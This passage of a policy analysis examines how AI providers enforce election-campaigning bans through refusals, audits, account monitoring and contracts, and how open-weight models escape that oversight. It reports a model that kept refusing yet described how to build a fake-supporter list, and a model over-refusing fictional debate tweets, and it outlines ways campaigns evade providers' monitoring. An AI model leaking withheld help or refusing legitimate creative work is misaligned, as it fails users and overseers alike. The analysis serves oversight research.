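(Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The Claude.ai figure in their row is for Fable 5.1.)

On these figures, the models failed in roughly one long conversation in ten. Most margins of error are 4 to 6 points, so the differences between models may be noise. Fable 5's score on Claude.ai rose from 91 percent in July to 93 percent in September, after what Anthropic calls routine updates to its tests.

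An overall score can also hide consistent failure in one scenario. A model that failed all ten conversations in one scenario and passed everything else would still score about 92 percent. The system cards don't give results for each scenario, so they don't show how often Claude agreed to help target voters by psychological profile, the scenario closest to ordinary campaign work. Anthropic's November policy no longer has a specific rule against targeting, so the right response in that scenario may have changed.

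A model can refuse a request and still reveal some of what it is withholding. When a simulated user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities, the model kept declining, but Anthropic found that it described how to make one.

Refusals stop models from doing tasks they are otherwise able to do. In April, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice. The July version of the test included an operation to discourage people from voting, a kind of task that a model can recognise as forbidden from the instructions alone.

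Anthropic chose the prompts for these tests and has an interest in good results. But unlike the press tests, its tests measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful answers, which makes them more informative in that respect.

### What a model cannot see

OpenAI's ban is harder to enforce through refusals because a forbidden request can look exactly like a permitted one. For example, three users might each request a paragraph asking for $20 to help a school board candidate. A volunteer might read it aloud at a party, a teacher might use it in a lesson on rhetoric, and a campaign might email it to 200,000 people. Only the mass email clearly falls under the ban, but all three requests may be identical. A request may not mention who will send the paragraph, how many people will get it or what software will deliver it, and if it does, the model usually can't check those details.

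Suppose 1,000 people request that paragraph in identical words, 300 of them for mass campaign emails and 700 for permitted uses. The model can't tell them apart, so it can only refuse some fraction of all the requests. Refusing more of them stops more violations, but it also blocks seven permitted uses for every three violations stopped. These numbers are invented, but a more capable model would face the same problem, because the request doesn't include how the paragraph will be used.

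Some real users explain what they are doing, and a model can use those explanations to make better decisions. But if it refuses only those who mention a mailing list, it penalises them for being open.

Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the Washington Post in 2023 that the company wanted to avoid wrongly blocking material such as disease-prevention campaigns and small businesses' marketing, Engadget reported. She conceded that the "nuanced" rules would be hard to enforce. At the time, the policy made an exception for grassroots advocacy campaigns, so whether a request was permitted could depend on which organisation made it.

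The Republican strategist Eric Wilson makes a related complaint that the current rules let a campaign use ChatGPT to work out its early-childhood education policy but not to write a post promoting it, according to the Post's account on Slashdot. This distinction is hard to enforce because a one-sentence summary of the policy could serve as the post.

Scale is equally hard to detect from a single request. A campaign can ask for 500 versions of a text message in 500 separate API requests, each of which looks like a request for one message. Only a system that examines the whole account could detect the pattern. OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the company had set up a team in October to prevent uses that violate its terms.

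Refusal might work better against campaign chatbots. To answer voters' questions about a candidate, a bot usually needs instructions that name the candidate and describe the job. These instructions give the model most of the information it needs to recognise a use that OpenAI forbids, and much more than a request for a single email does. The model might still wrongly refuse a researcher or a teacher running a simulation. The press tests asked for individual messages, so they don't show how often ChatGPT's underlying models would refuse to run such a bot.

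### What a good audit would measure

An audit has to repeat each prompt many times. Estimating a refusal rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 96 independent attempts (0.25 × (1.96 / 0.1)²). The attempts should be spread over several weeks, since a provider can change its model or its instructions at any time. They should also use several accounts, since ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations.

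CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton research centre's study of the election information that ChatGPT gives voters. Just before the midterms, 160 users in five states asked the same questions from their own accounts, each asking twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the answers for partisan slant. Although the study did not examine whether the policies hold, the same design could show whether ChatGPT refuses a consultant with months of campaign work in her account more often than it refuses a new user.

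Auditors should also test the API, which vendors and campaigns with programmers use. Consumer chat products include the provider's own instructions to the model, which can greatly change its responses. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 percent of the time through the API without those instructions and 94 percent on Claude.ai. The model's election scores were similar on both, but results may differ for other providers' models or in tests of a ban on campaigning.

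Testing a model with single prompts also reveals little about AI texting. Tom Carroll of Convos told NPR that his company's bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, which a model is unlikely to refuse to write. Any persuasion comes in the exchange that follows, and Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said some people talk to his firm's agent for hours.

A better test would run a small imitation campaign from start to finish. The auditors would invent a candidate and a voter list, then have the model divide the list into groups, write messages for each group and answer volunteers who play voters. They would record whether the provider stopped the operation and how much usable material it had produced by then. If the model answered every prompt but the provider closed the account on the second day, a test of refusals would record a complete failure, although the provider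 had enforced its rule.

The auditors would also have to decide in advance which requests the policy forbids. OpenAI's guidance probably bans a fundraising email to a whole mailing list, but a user who asks for the email may not mention the list. Without an agreed reading of the policy, nobody can say which of ChatGPT's two answers to the Post was the mistake.

To measure wrongful refusals, testers need to pair each forbidden request with a similar but permitted one, such as a nonpartisan group's reminder to register or a health department's text to mothers about vaccines. Anthropic's legitimate prompts serve this purpose, but even if they were representative, zero refusals in 300 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent, or 10,000 wrongful refusals per million legitimate requests.

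Some refusals are also hard to classify. Opus 5 declined to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of fictional people, because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, but a novelist or a teacher could have made the same request. Civic groups should have a say in which refusals an audit counts as errors, since they would bear much of the harm from mistaken refusals.

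An audit of this kind would probably break the rules it was testing, and the provider could suspend the researchers' accounts. In a note added to its 2024 test, Mozilla warned that punishing public-interest researchers "is not a good look". If researchers asked for permission first, the provider would know which accounts to watch. Providers could instead promise not to penalise audits that send nothing to real voters, and let researchers identify their accounts only after the test.

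## What providers' monitoring can detect

A provider can examine the account behind a set of requests even if the model answered all of them. Over days or weeks, it can see how many requests the account sends, how similar they are and what instructions come with them, and it can suspend the account if they suggest a banned use.

Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for signs of violations, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. In an older description of its election work, Anthropic also said that people review the automated systems' performance and that it audits what its API customers use Claude for.

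Providers need to judge whole accounts because even a very accurate classifier will flag some innocent heavy users. Suppose it flags one innocent request in 10,000. Someone who sends ten innocent requests has a 0.1 percent chance of being flagged, but a business that sends 1,000 has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9999^1000). A provider that investigated every account with a single flag would spend much of its time on its heaviest users. It would do better to look for accounts with a high share of flagged requests, or with several kinds of evidence against them.

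### Signals in an account's traffic

The table lists the main kinds of evidence, with a use that OpenAI bans and a permitted one that would look much the same.

| Signal | Banned use it could reveal | Permitted use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a content classifier rates as campaign advocacy | Mass campaign emails | A speech or a phone script |
| High volume | Automated replies to voters | A shop's customer-service bot |
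| Many variants of one template | Messages for different groups of voters | A charity's letters to its donors |
| Voter-file fields in prompts | Personalisation, or matching voters to messages | Analysis of turnout |
| Instructions to speak for a candidate | A public campaign chatbot | Debate practice, or a classroom simulation |
| Links to texting or email tools | Automated outreach | Texts telling volunteers when their shifts start |
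| Payment and identity | Any of these, by a known campaign | The same campaign's internal memos |

Request volume is a weaker sign of campaign use than it seems. If each of the 21,316 conversations reported in Wisconsin included six replies, they would total about 128,000 requests, or about 6,000 a day over three weeks. A busy online shop's customer-service bot could make as many. A fundraising email to 200,000 people may need only one request, so a very large mailing can leave the provider almost nothing to detect.

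Templated requests are easier to recognise because software can measure how much wording an account's recent requests share. If 500 requests differ only in a first name, a town and an issue, a program is probably filling in a template. A content classifier can then separate a charity's letters from a candidate's. But a campaign can avoid this pattern by requesting the template once and filling in the blanks with its own mailing software. The messages would be less personalised, but the experiments suggest that personalisation adds little persuasive effect.

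A voter file includes each person's registered party, precinct and past turnout. Few businesses have a reason to put all of these into a prompt, so their presence is good evidence of political work, but that work may be allowed, since OpenAI lets campaigns analyse data. Academic experiments are even harder to tell apart from banned uses. In a provider's logs, Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment would look like a campaign personalising its messages. A campaign can also avoid leaving this evidence by keeping voter data out of its prompts and asking only for a message that would appeal to "anxious homeowners".

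The best evidence of a campaign chatbot is probably its system prompt, the standing instructions that name the candidate and describe the bot's job. The developer's software sends this prompt with every request, so a classifier has thousands of chances to detect it. A campaign might use a similar prompt to have a model play the opponent in debate practice, and a teacher might use one to let pupils question an imaginary candidate, but those bots would talk to a handful of people rather than thousands of strangers.

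Anthropic allows campaign chatbots that disclose they are AI, so it would read the same prompt to judge whether the chatbot discloses this. An instruction to pose as a human volunteer would be strong evidence of a violation. The lack of an instruction to disclose would prove little, since the developer may put the disclosure in the product's interface instead.

When a model is connected to other software, the provider can see where a message is going, which the text alone doesn't show. If a developer gives the model access to a texting service, the model writes a command containing a phone number and a message, and the provider can see that command. A vendor can easily avoid this by having its own program pass the model's reply to the phone network. The provider then sees only an ordinary request and answer.

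Providers can identify some campaigns from payment details without reading any messages. OpenAI presumably has a billing name for each of the 39 congressional candidates whose subscriptions the Washington Post counted. But billing names don't show what a campaign is doing with the model, and they miss consultants, vendors and staff with personal accounts. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud company may be billed by that company instead, which may be one reason Anthropic works with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud to detect election-related harms.

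### Finding 100 violators among a million accounts

Even good signals produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to campaigns that break its rules. Its classifier catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, so it flags 95 violating accounts and about 10,000 others.

The classifier finds 95 of the 100 violators. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 accounts, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 flagged accounts, fewer than 1 percent are violators. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged account, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours.

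Now suppose the provider checks the flagged accounts for a second signal, such as voter-file fields, that catches 80 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent accounts. If the two signals are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely, 76 violators and 100 innocent accounts remain flagged. About 43 percent of the flags are now correct, and staff could review all 176 in 15 hours. However, the second check misses 19 violators that the first had flagged.

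Real signals are less independent than this because the innocent customers that a classifier mistakes for campaigns include unions, pollsters, voter registration groups and political scientists. They also handle voter data and send many similar messages. Suppose the second signal wrongly flags 30 percent of these customers instead of 1 percent.

| Test | Violators flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
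|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| With an independent second signal | 76 | 100 | 43% |
| With a second signal that shares the classifier's mistakes | 76 | 3,000 | 2.5% |

Violators' behaviour can also weaken several signals at once. A campaign that spreads its requests over ten accounts makes both its volume and its templates harder to detect, so adding a template detector to a volume detector may not help to find it.

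Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations analyzed from one week contained requests that violated the company's election integrity policies. That is 20 per million, a fifth of the invented rate in the example, although it counts conversations rather than accounts. At that rate, about one in 530 flags from the same classifier would be correct.

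If the percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents only about five conversations. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 47 per million. A method that wrongly labelled one innocent conversation in 100,000 as a violation would produce two or three of the five. The figure also reflects the policy in force at the time, which allowed campaigns to use Claude for ordinary writing, so it doesn't measure how much traffic OpenAI's broader ban would cover.

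False alarms probably increase just before an election, when campaigns are busiest. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, up from 0.51 percent a few weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If most false alarms come from innocent conversations about elections, a classifier would produce about ten times as many that day.

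A provider could improve these odds by having campaigns register. If 2,000 campaigns did so, including all 100 violators, the classifier would flag 95 violators and 19 others, so 83 percent of its flags would be correct. The real share would be lower, because campaigns' permitted work looks so much like their banned work. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20 percent of law-abiding campaigns, only one flag in five would be correct. That would still be far better than searching a million accounts, but the worst violators would have the least reason to register.

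In 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register. Rijo reports that Anthropic's current policy lets verified customers apply for adjusted safeguards through two programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A similar program for campaigns would need to offer them something in return, such as a promise to warn them before any suspension.

### The enforcement record

OpenAI's first known dispute with a political customer was over a 2023 press release from FiscalNote, so it required no monitoring of traffic. FiscalNote told Semafor that it never intended to break the rules, and it replaced the offending lines with a note that ChatGPT could be used only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

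OpenAI's suspension of Delphi in January 2024 over Dean.Bot, Delphi's Dean Phillips chatbot, was more serious. OpenAI's monitoring could well have detected the bot from its system prompt, but staff could also have heard about the bot or talked to it. The case shows that OpenAI would act against a campaign chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the company could find one its makers kept quiet about. The same is true of the Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chatbot, which OpenAI also cut off.

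Anthropic has come closest to publishing a count of campaign violations. In 2024 it took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators, according to its review of that year. The violations it found were mainly political campaigning, but it named no campaign and did not separate professional campaigns from individuals.

One hundred actions is few for a year. At the 2026 rate of 0.002 percent, five million conversations would contain 100 violations, and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 of "millions of ordinary conversations happening every day". A few days of current traffic would therefore contain as many violations as Anthropic acted on in 2024. Claude presumably had fewer users then, but Anthropic's rules also forbade much more. Anthropic probably left most violations unpunished, although Claude may have refused many of the requests.

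Both companies also publish reports on misuse they have investigated, mainly covert operations. In June 2026 OpenAI described two that used ChatGPT to influence American debates, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. In one, users whom OpenAI linked to a Chinese government contractor made comic strips that blamed data centres for high electricity prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the strips next to links to genuine news stories. In the other, a group that OpenAI couldn't identify made cartoons attacking President Trump's tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI banned the accounts and said that neither operation had attracted much attention.

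OpenAI could connect these images to posts on X because the operations depended on being public. An investigator who finds a comic strip in a user's account can search for it online and see who is posting it. A campaign's text messages go to private phones, so an investigator has much less to search for. The covert operations also hid who was behind them, which makes a violation easier to establish than when a campaign signs its messages.

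Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes a 40-page chapter on influence operations. Its overview lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and "politically motivated individuals", but no campaign by a candidate or party. In its policy announcement a month later, Anthropic said the influence cases involved state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms running fake accounts and invented news sites.

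The absence of campaigns from that list is weak evidence of how many broke the rules. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. Its rules during those months also allowed a campaign to use Claude to write a truthful fundraising email. They prohibited a campaign from personalising its texts with voter data, but such a case would probably not have been notable enough to list alongside a network of fake newspapers.

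### The election war rooms

OpenAI's most visible effort, at the end of the midterm campaign, was its Election Operations Center, which the press called a war room. The centre was to stay open until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would bring the company's teams together to "respond quickly to emerging issues and enforce our policies". He also mentioned helping people find voting information and keeping "bad actors" from spreading their content faster. Parks adds that the centre was to watch for OpenAI's own models "acting in a rogue way".

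OpenAI and Anthropic each set up an election war room for the first time, according to 陈 (2026), *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, a report from the Chinese outlet The Paper.

A central team can shorten the time between a flag and a decision, which matters when a campaign has only days left. But news of OpenAI's centre appeared on 28 October, six days before the election. By then vendors had been texting voters for months, and the Wisconsin race was long over. The examples in the coverage were mostly about false voting information and deceptive images. One safeguard produced cartoons when users asked for realistic pictures of scenes such as long queues at polling stations. Such measures do not address a truthful text message that a model has written for 100,000 people.

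After the election, Anthropic reported that misuse had "remained rare". OpenAI promises in its election guidance to restrict or end abusers' access, but the guidance doesn't include the number of campaign violations or name any campaign. Semafor pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI, unlike most social media companies, didn't regularly publish how often it caught violators. OpenAI began publishing reports on its investigations in 2024, but readers can't tell from selected cases how many violations it missed or how many innocent customers it penalised.

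Providers could publish more useful statistics without naming customers. They could count flags, human reviews, warnings and suspensions separately for each rule. They could also report how many suspensions they reversed on appeal, to give outsiders a rough idea of how often flags are wrong.

The American political products that OpenAI is known to have acted against were FiscalNote's software and the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots. The makers of all three wanted publicity for them. No provider is publicly known to have discovered, from traffic alone, an American campaign mass-producing messages in private. Providers may have done so without announcing it, and a vendor that lost its account would have little reason to tell its clients why.

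### Private conversations and deleted logs

To find more violations, providers would have to examine more of what their customers write. A campaign's requests can contain its strategy, unpublished polling and opponent research. If the campaign uses an AI texting service, the requests also contain voters' replies, which may mention a health problem or a relative's immigration status. Those voters have no contract with the provider and may not know that it receives their messages. OpenAI says it monitors "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes".

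Some business customers obtain zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have obvious reasons to want this, and a campaign vendor could have legitimate ones too.

Such a contract weakens some signals much more than others. Software can still check each request as it arrives, so it could recognise a system prompt that tells the model to speak for a candidate. The provider also still has to count requests for billing. But to find a template by comparing this week's messages with last week's, it would have to keep something derived from them, such as a numerical fingerprint of each request, and the contract might forbid that. A reviewer who receives a flag may have no text to read. In the invented example, staff would have 10,094 flagged accounts without the text they needed to find the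 95 violators.

Providers can learn about general patterns without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio automatically sorts conversations into groups of related topics with short descriptions. An analyst might see what share of conversations involved translating election information, without seeing the messages. Anthropic reported that in the week of the 2024 American election, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics in about two-thirds of election-related conversations. Smaller shares involved translations or educational material.

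Outsiders can also use this kind of data. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* draws on Anthropic's Economic Index, a usage dataset, and finds that people mostly seek information from Claude rather than recommendations, and do so more as elections approach. If a provider published a category for campaign writing, researchers could track its growth without access to anyone's account.

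Topic groups are less suited to catching violators. Five conversations in 250,000 may be too few to form a group, and a tool that protects privacy has to hide very small groups anyway, because a description of three people's conversations could identify them. A larger group, such as "drafting political text messages", would show that the activity exists but not which accounts are doing it. To act, Anthropic would have to examine individual accounts, which would intrude on users' privacy in ways that Clio avoids. Anthropic therefore describes the tool as a complement to its enforcement.

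These published figures also leave out API customers, the group that matters most for AI texting. Anthropic's 2024 election chart used Clio on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, and its 2026 percentages also describe Claude.ai. A vendor that runs thousands of conversations a day would normally use the API, so its conversations with voters would not appear in either analysis. Violations could be much more common among vendors even if the rate on Claude.ai is low.

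### Suspensions that look partisan

Even a provider that applied its rules evenly could seem biased. The AAPC's 2026 survey had about as many Republicans as Democrats, but more of the Republicans used AI every day. If every daily user were equally likely to break a rule and lose access, 57 percent of the suspended consultants would be Republicans. The imbalance would be much larger for synthetic video, because Republicans paid for 81 percent of the AI-made advertisements in the October count.

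Republicans could plausibly complain about the totals, and Democrats could plausibly complain that a provider that tolerated the advertisements to avoid those totals was helping Republicans. The provider could defend itself by showing that it treated similar conduct alike, but it might have to reveal customers' private requests. Announcing the suspension of a foreign propaganda network is easier because no American party will defend the network. This may help explain why the public record contains so many foreign operations and so few campaigns, though no evidence shows that fear of partisan complaints has stopped a provider from acting.

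Mistaken suspensions also do more harm near an election. A shop that wrongly loses its account for five days can make up the sales later, but a campaign suspended on the Thursday before election day can't recover the lost time. Anthropic's November policy lets the company act on suspicion, but under it an automatic block doesn't prove a violation, Rijo notes. The policy's milder penalties suit that standard of evidence. If 43 percent of flags are right, suspending every flagged account would punish more innocent customers than guilty ones. Sending warnings instead would do far less harm and would alert campaigns that hadn't read the rules, but it could also prompt campaigns that were knowingly breaking them to change their methods to avoid detection.

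## Open-weight models and vendors beyond the provider's view

A campaign that loses its account can switch to another provider, an open-weight model or a vendor. After OpenAI's suspensions in the 2024 race, the Kennedy chatbot came back on another provider's model, and the group behind the Phillips chatbot reportedly planned to use an open-source one. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and a campaign that switches has little reason to announce it.

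A provider can therefore catch most violators and still reduce persuasion only modestly. Suppose 100 campaigns break a provider's rules and the provider cuts off 60 of them. Ten of those stop using AI, and the other 50 switch to a model that is 80 percent as persuasive. The number of campaigns using AI falls by 10 percent, and total persuasion falls by 20 percent (40 + 50 × 0.8 = 80).

It also matters where the 50 go, because Anthropic can require bots running on Claude to disclose that they are AI, but no AI company can check a model running on a campaign's own computers.

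### How persuasive an open-weight model can be

In the 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained an open-weight model to persuade and compared it with leading closed models. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a laptop. The table gives the shift in attitudes on British policy questions, in points on a 0-to-100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

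| Model | Without persuasion training | With persuasion training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 (5.1 to 6.8) | 9.0 (8.1 to 9.9) |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 (6.9 to 8.4) | 9.8 (9.0 to 10.5) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 (7.3 to 9.8) | 8.4 (7.1 to 9.7) |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 (10.1 to 12.8) | 11.5 (10.2 to 12.8) |

Training raised the small Llama model's effect by half, to about the level of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models can be made as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". That does not hold for GPT-4.5, which was still about 2.5 points more persuasive than the trained Llama.

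The trained Llama depended on OpenAI, because the reward model that picked its replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. A campaign that copied this set-up exactly would have to send OpenAI every conversation, with all the draft replies. It could build the reward model on an open-weight model instead, but the study didn't test that. A small Llama trained only by imitation, without a reward model, moved people by 6.7 points.

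Few campaigns could do the training anyway. A texting vendor may have as many past conversations as the researchers used, but it usually doesn't know which ones changed someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share most transcripts from the 2026 contest with outsiders, partly because transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects could help someone train such a model.

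However, a campaign may not need to train a model itself. The researchers had given the Llama models only basic training in conversation, whereas developers usually release versions with much more. The *Science* study also tested a developer's version, a 72-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba's Qwen series. It moved people's views by 8.7 points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-4o in the same experiment and 6.3 for the researchers' own version of the same Qwen model.

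Election experiments support the same conclusion. In Poland, Lin and colleagues ran some bots on an OpenAI model and others on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. Among participants with average starting views, the gap in candidate preference between those who talked to one side's bot and those who talked to the other's was 7.6 points with the OpenAI model and 11.3 with the DeepSeek model. The difference between the models could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval makes it unlikely that DeepSeek's gap was more than 2.5 points smaller than OpenAI's.

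Open-weight models weren't consistently less accurate either. In the Canadian experiment, the bots' claims averaged 81 on a 0-to-100 accuracy scale with the OpenAI model, 79 with DeepSeek and 82 with Llama. When Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies about Harris and Trump, an open-weight Qwen model scored highest, at 62, and an open-weight Llama model lowest, at 38. GPT-4o scored 54. For a campaign worried about false claims, which open-weight model it picks therefore matters more than whether the model is open.

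### The loss in late 2026

Both open and closed models have improved since these comparisons were made, and no published experiment compares the persuasiveness of the best open-weight models of late 2026 with that of the best closed ones. The 2026 contest found an effect of 13.9 points for closed models, but comparing this with the small Llama's 9.0 is misleading because the contest used only issues that the debaters had picked and a single style of argument, while the *Science* study averaged over many issues and styles.

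Among models with the same later training, larger ones persuade better, by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. An open-weight model trained with a tenth of a closed model's computing power might therefore be about 2 points behind. Closed models also differ from each other. In the November round of the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 had about 63 percent of the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A campaign that switched from Claude to Grok might lose as much persuasive effect as one that switched to a good open-weight model.

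A campaign using a good open-weight model as released would probably lose between nothing and a third of the persuasive effect of the best closed model. The DeepSeek and Qwen results support the lower end. The upper end is roughly the gap between the large untrained Llama and GPT-4.5.

Losing a third of the effect would matter in a close race, but the campaign could make up for it with more conversations. If the 21,316 conversations reported in Wisconsin had won 853 votes with a closed model, a model with two-thirds of the effect would have won 569. To win the other 284, the group would have needed 2.7 percent of recipients to converse instead of 1.8 percent.

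The loss may also be smaller in text messages. In the 2026 contest, limiting the AI to the length and speed of a human's messages reduced its effect by 4.2 points, more than the gap between the trained small Llama and GPT-4.5. A bot that can send only 50 words at a time can't use much of a larger model's ability to produce facts quickly, though no experiment has compared open and closed models under that limit.

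### Licences that nobody can check

Many open-weight models have licences that don't mention politics. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences, let people use the work for any purpose if they keep the required notices when they pass it on. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, with a short usage policy that requires users to comply with the law. A campaign can apparently run a mass-texting bot on an OpenAI model without breaking the company's terms if it downloads the model instead of paying for access.

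Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 are stricter, but they don't ban campaigning. They forbid disinformation, spam, impersonating people without permission and presenting the model's output as human-written. A Llama bot would break them by posing as a volunteer, but not by introducing itself as a virtual assistant. In this respect, Meta's terms resemble Anthropic's current policy more than OpenAI's.

Meta has no practical way to notice a breach, because it receives none of the requests or answers. A voter who complains can show Meta a screenshot, but a 50-word text offers little evidence of which model wrote it. Meta requires companies that build products on Llama 3.1 to display the words "Built with Llama", but a vendor that ignores the other rules can leave the notice off too. If Meta did learn of a breach, it could end the licence and demand that the vendor delete the model, but it might have to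 go to court to enforce this.

A hosting company may see more of a campaign's use of an open-weight model than the developer does. Large models need expensive hardware, so many campaigns would rent it. Some hosts run the model themselves and sell access through an API, so they receive every request and can set their own rules on political use. If a host only rents out a server and the campaign installs the model, the host ordinarily doesn't see the prompts.

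### Vendors that don't name their models

The companies that text voters with AI say little about whose models they use. Neither NPR nor Campaigns & Elections named the model behind Convos, Vector Political or Akillion in its coverage. NPR describes Akillion as a platform that lets people run their own language models or bots. That could mean clients run an open-weight model they control, or only that they write their own instructions for a chatbot.

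Campaigns & Elections reports that Convos uses a client's material to "train" its agent, a word that is equally ambiguous. It can mean changing a model's parameters or, more loosely, pasting a candidate's platform into the prompt. With a closed model, the provider would receive the pasted platform along with the voters' messages.

As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the Wisconsin operation broke any AI company's rules. The bot violated OpenAI's ban if it ran on OpenAI's API, but if it ran on a downloaded Qwen model, there may have been no rule against it.

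A provider that receives a vendor's traffic can often tell which candidate a request is for, because the prompt usually names the candidate. But a vendor can hide the name by writing "the candidate" in the prompt and having its own software insert the name into each reply. The candidate's biography and policies might still identify her, but only if someone at the provider looked.

The provider has more trouble finding out who is paying. The client in Wisconsin was an outside group, not Chris Taylor's campaign, but either might have supplied the same material about her record. Under Anthropic's rules, which of them is the client can matter if the bot speaks in the candidate's voice.

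### What a contract could require

Providers could get some of this information by requiring it in their contracts with vendors. The simplest requirement would be a list of clients, with the legal name of whoever pays. For federal races, the provider could compare the list with campaign finance filings, which show larger payments to vendors. This could expose a vendor that left out a client, but it would miss payments made through a consultant.

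Vendors would probably resist, because their clients prefer not to publicize their use of AI texting. A confidential list would reveal less than a public one, but the provider may also sell to those clients' opponents, so the contract would need to limit which of the provider's staff could read the list.

A contract could also require a separate API key for each client. A key is a secret code that software sends with every request to identify the account. If a vendor used one key for 50 clients and one of them broke the rules, the provider would have to either leave the violation alone or cut off the other 49 campaigns too, perhaps in the last week before an election. With separate keys, the provider could suspend only that client and see how much traffic each client generates. A dishonest vendor could send one client's messages under another's key, but it would have to hide the mismatch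 between the key and the candidate named in the prompts.

Audits could catch this kind of cheating. An auditor would draw a random sample of conversations from the vendor's record of delivered texts, then check that each AI reply matched a request under the right client's key. Replies with no matching request would suggest that the vendor was also using another model. If 5 percent of conversations broke the rules, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. If only 1 percent did, the auditor would need about 300 for the same chance. The vendor would have to hand over a complete delivery record, and the auditor would read voters' private messages.

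These terms suit a provider that allows campaign bots under conditions, as Anthropic does. They make less sense under OpenAI's ban, because a texting vendor that submitted a list of candidates would be admitting that its whole product was forbidden. OpenAI could instead require business customers to declare the names under which they sell their products and whether they serve campaigns. Staff could then check the declarations against vendors' websites, and a false answer would be easier to prove than a violation that had to be found in the traffic.

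Each demand also gives a vendor another reason to switch to an open-weight model. A provider that wants to keep vendors where it can monitor them has to offer something in return, such as better models, lower prices or protection from sudden suspension.

### The case that a ban still matters

Defenders of a ban can accept that it pushes some use elsewhere and still argue that it raises costs, deters established firms and gives a provider grounds for closing accounts.

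Switching to an open-weight model would add little to a vendor's costs. At the 5 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid for a model in their 2025 trial, the Wisconsin conversations would have cost about $1,066, or 1.3 percent of the reported $84,000 bill. Even if switching tripled that cost, the total bill would rise by only 2.5 percent. Setting up the model also takes an engineer's time, but if that work cost $20,000, a vendor with 100 clients could cover it by adding $200 to each bill.

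The same $20,000 could deter a single campaign without a programmer. A ban therefore most affects small campaigns that would otherwise have used the provider's model directly. Some will go without a model, as the provider intends. Others will hire a vendor, whose traffic may be harder for the provider to interpret than the campaign's own.

Established firms have more to lose from a public dispute with a provider, and FiscalNote changed its marketing after OpenAI objected. But Peerly and Scale to Win, which refuse to let AI write to voters, didn't cite providers' rules when they explained their refusal to NPR. The bans may have influenced them or other firms in private, but the reasons the two firms gave would apply without any ban.

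The most convincing argument for a written rule is that it gives providers grounds to close accounts. OpenAI could suspend Delphi over a publicly available chatbot without having to show that the bot had deceived or harmed a voter. If OpenAI had had no such rule, cutting off a candidate's supporters would have looked like taking sides. A provider can also enforce the rule after a tip from a journalist or a rival campaign, even where its own monitoring fails, but it can't enforce the rule against a vendor that runs its own model.

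That limit has an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive models could tilt political contests by deciding which positions those models will argue for. If a few companies controlled access to every persuasive model, a mistaken or partisan refusal could leave one side without a tool that its opponent had. With open-weight models available, that side could still campaign with AI, though with some loss of persuasive effect and at some extra cost.

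## Disclosure laws and other outside records

People outside the AI companies, such as journalists, rival campaigns and voters, can often find out who sent a message, who received it and what it cost, but they usually can't tell whether a model wrote it or which model did.

### Spending reports and advertising archives

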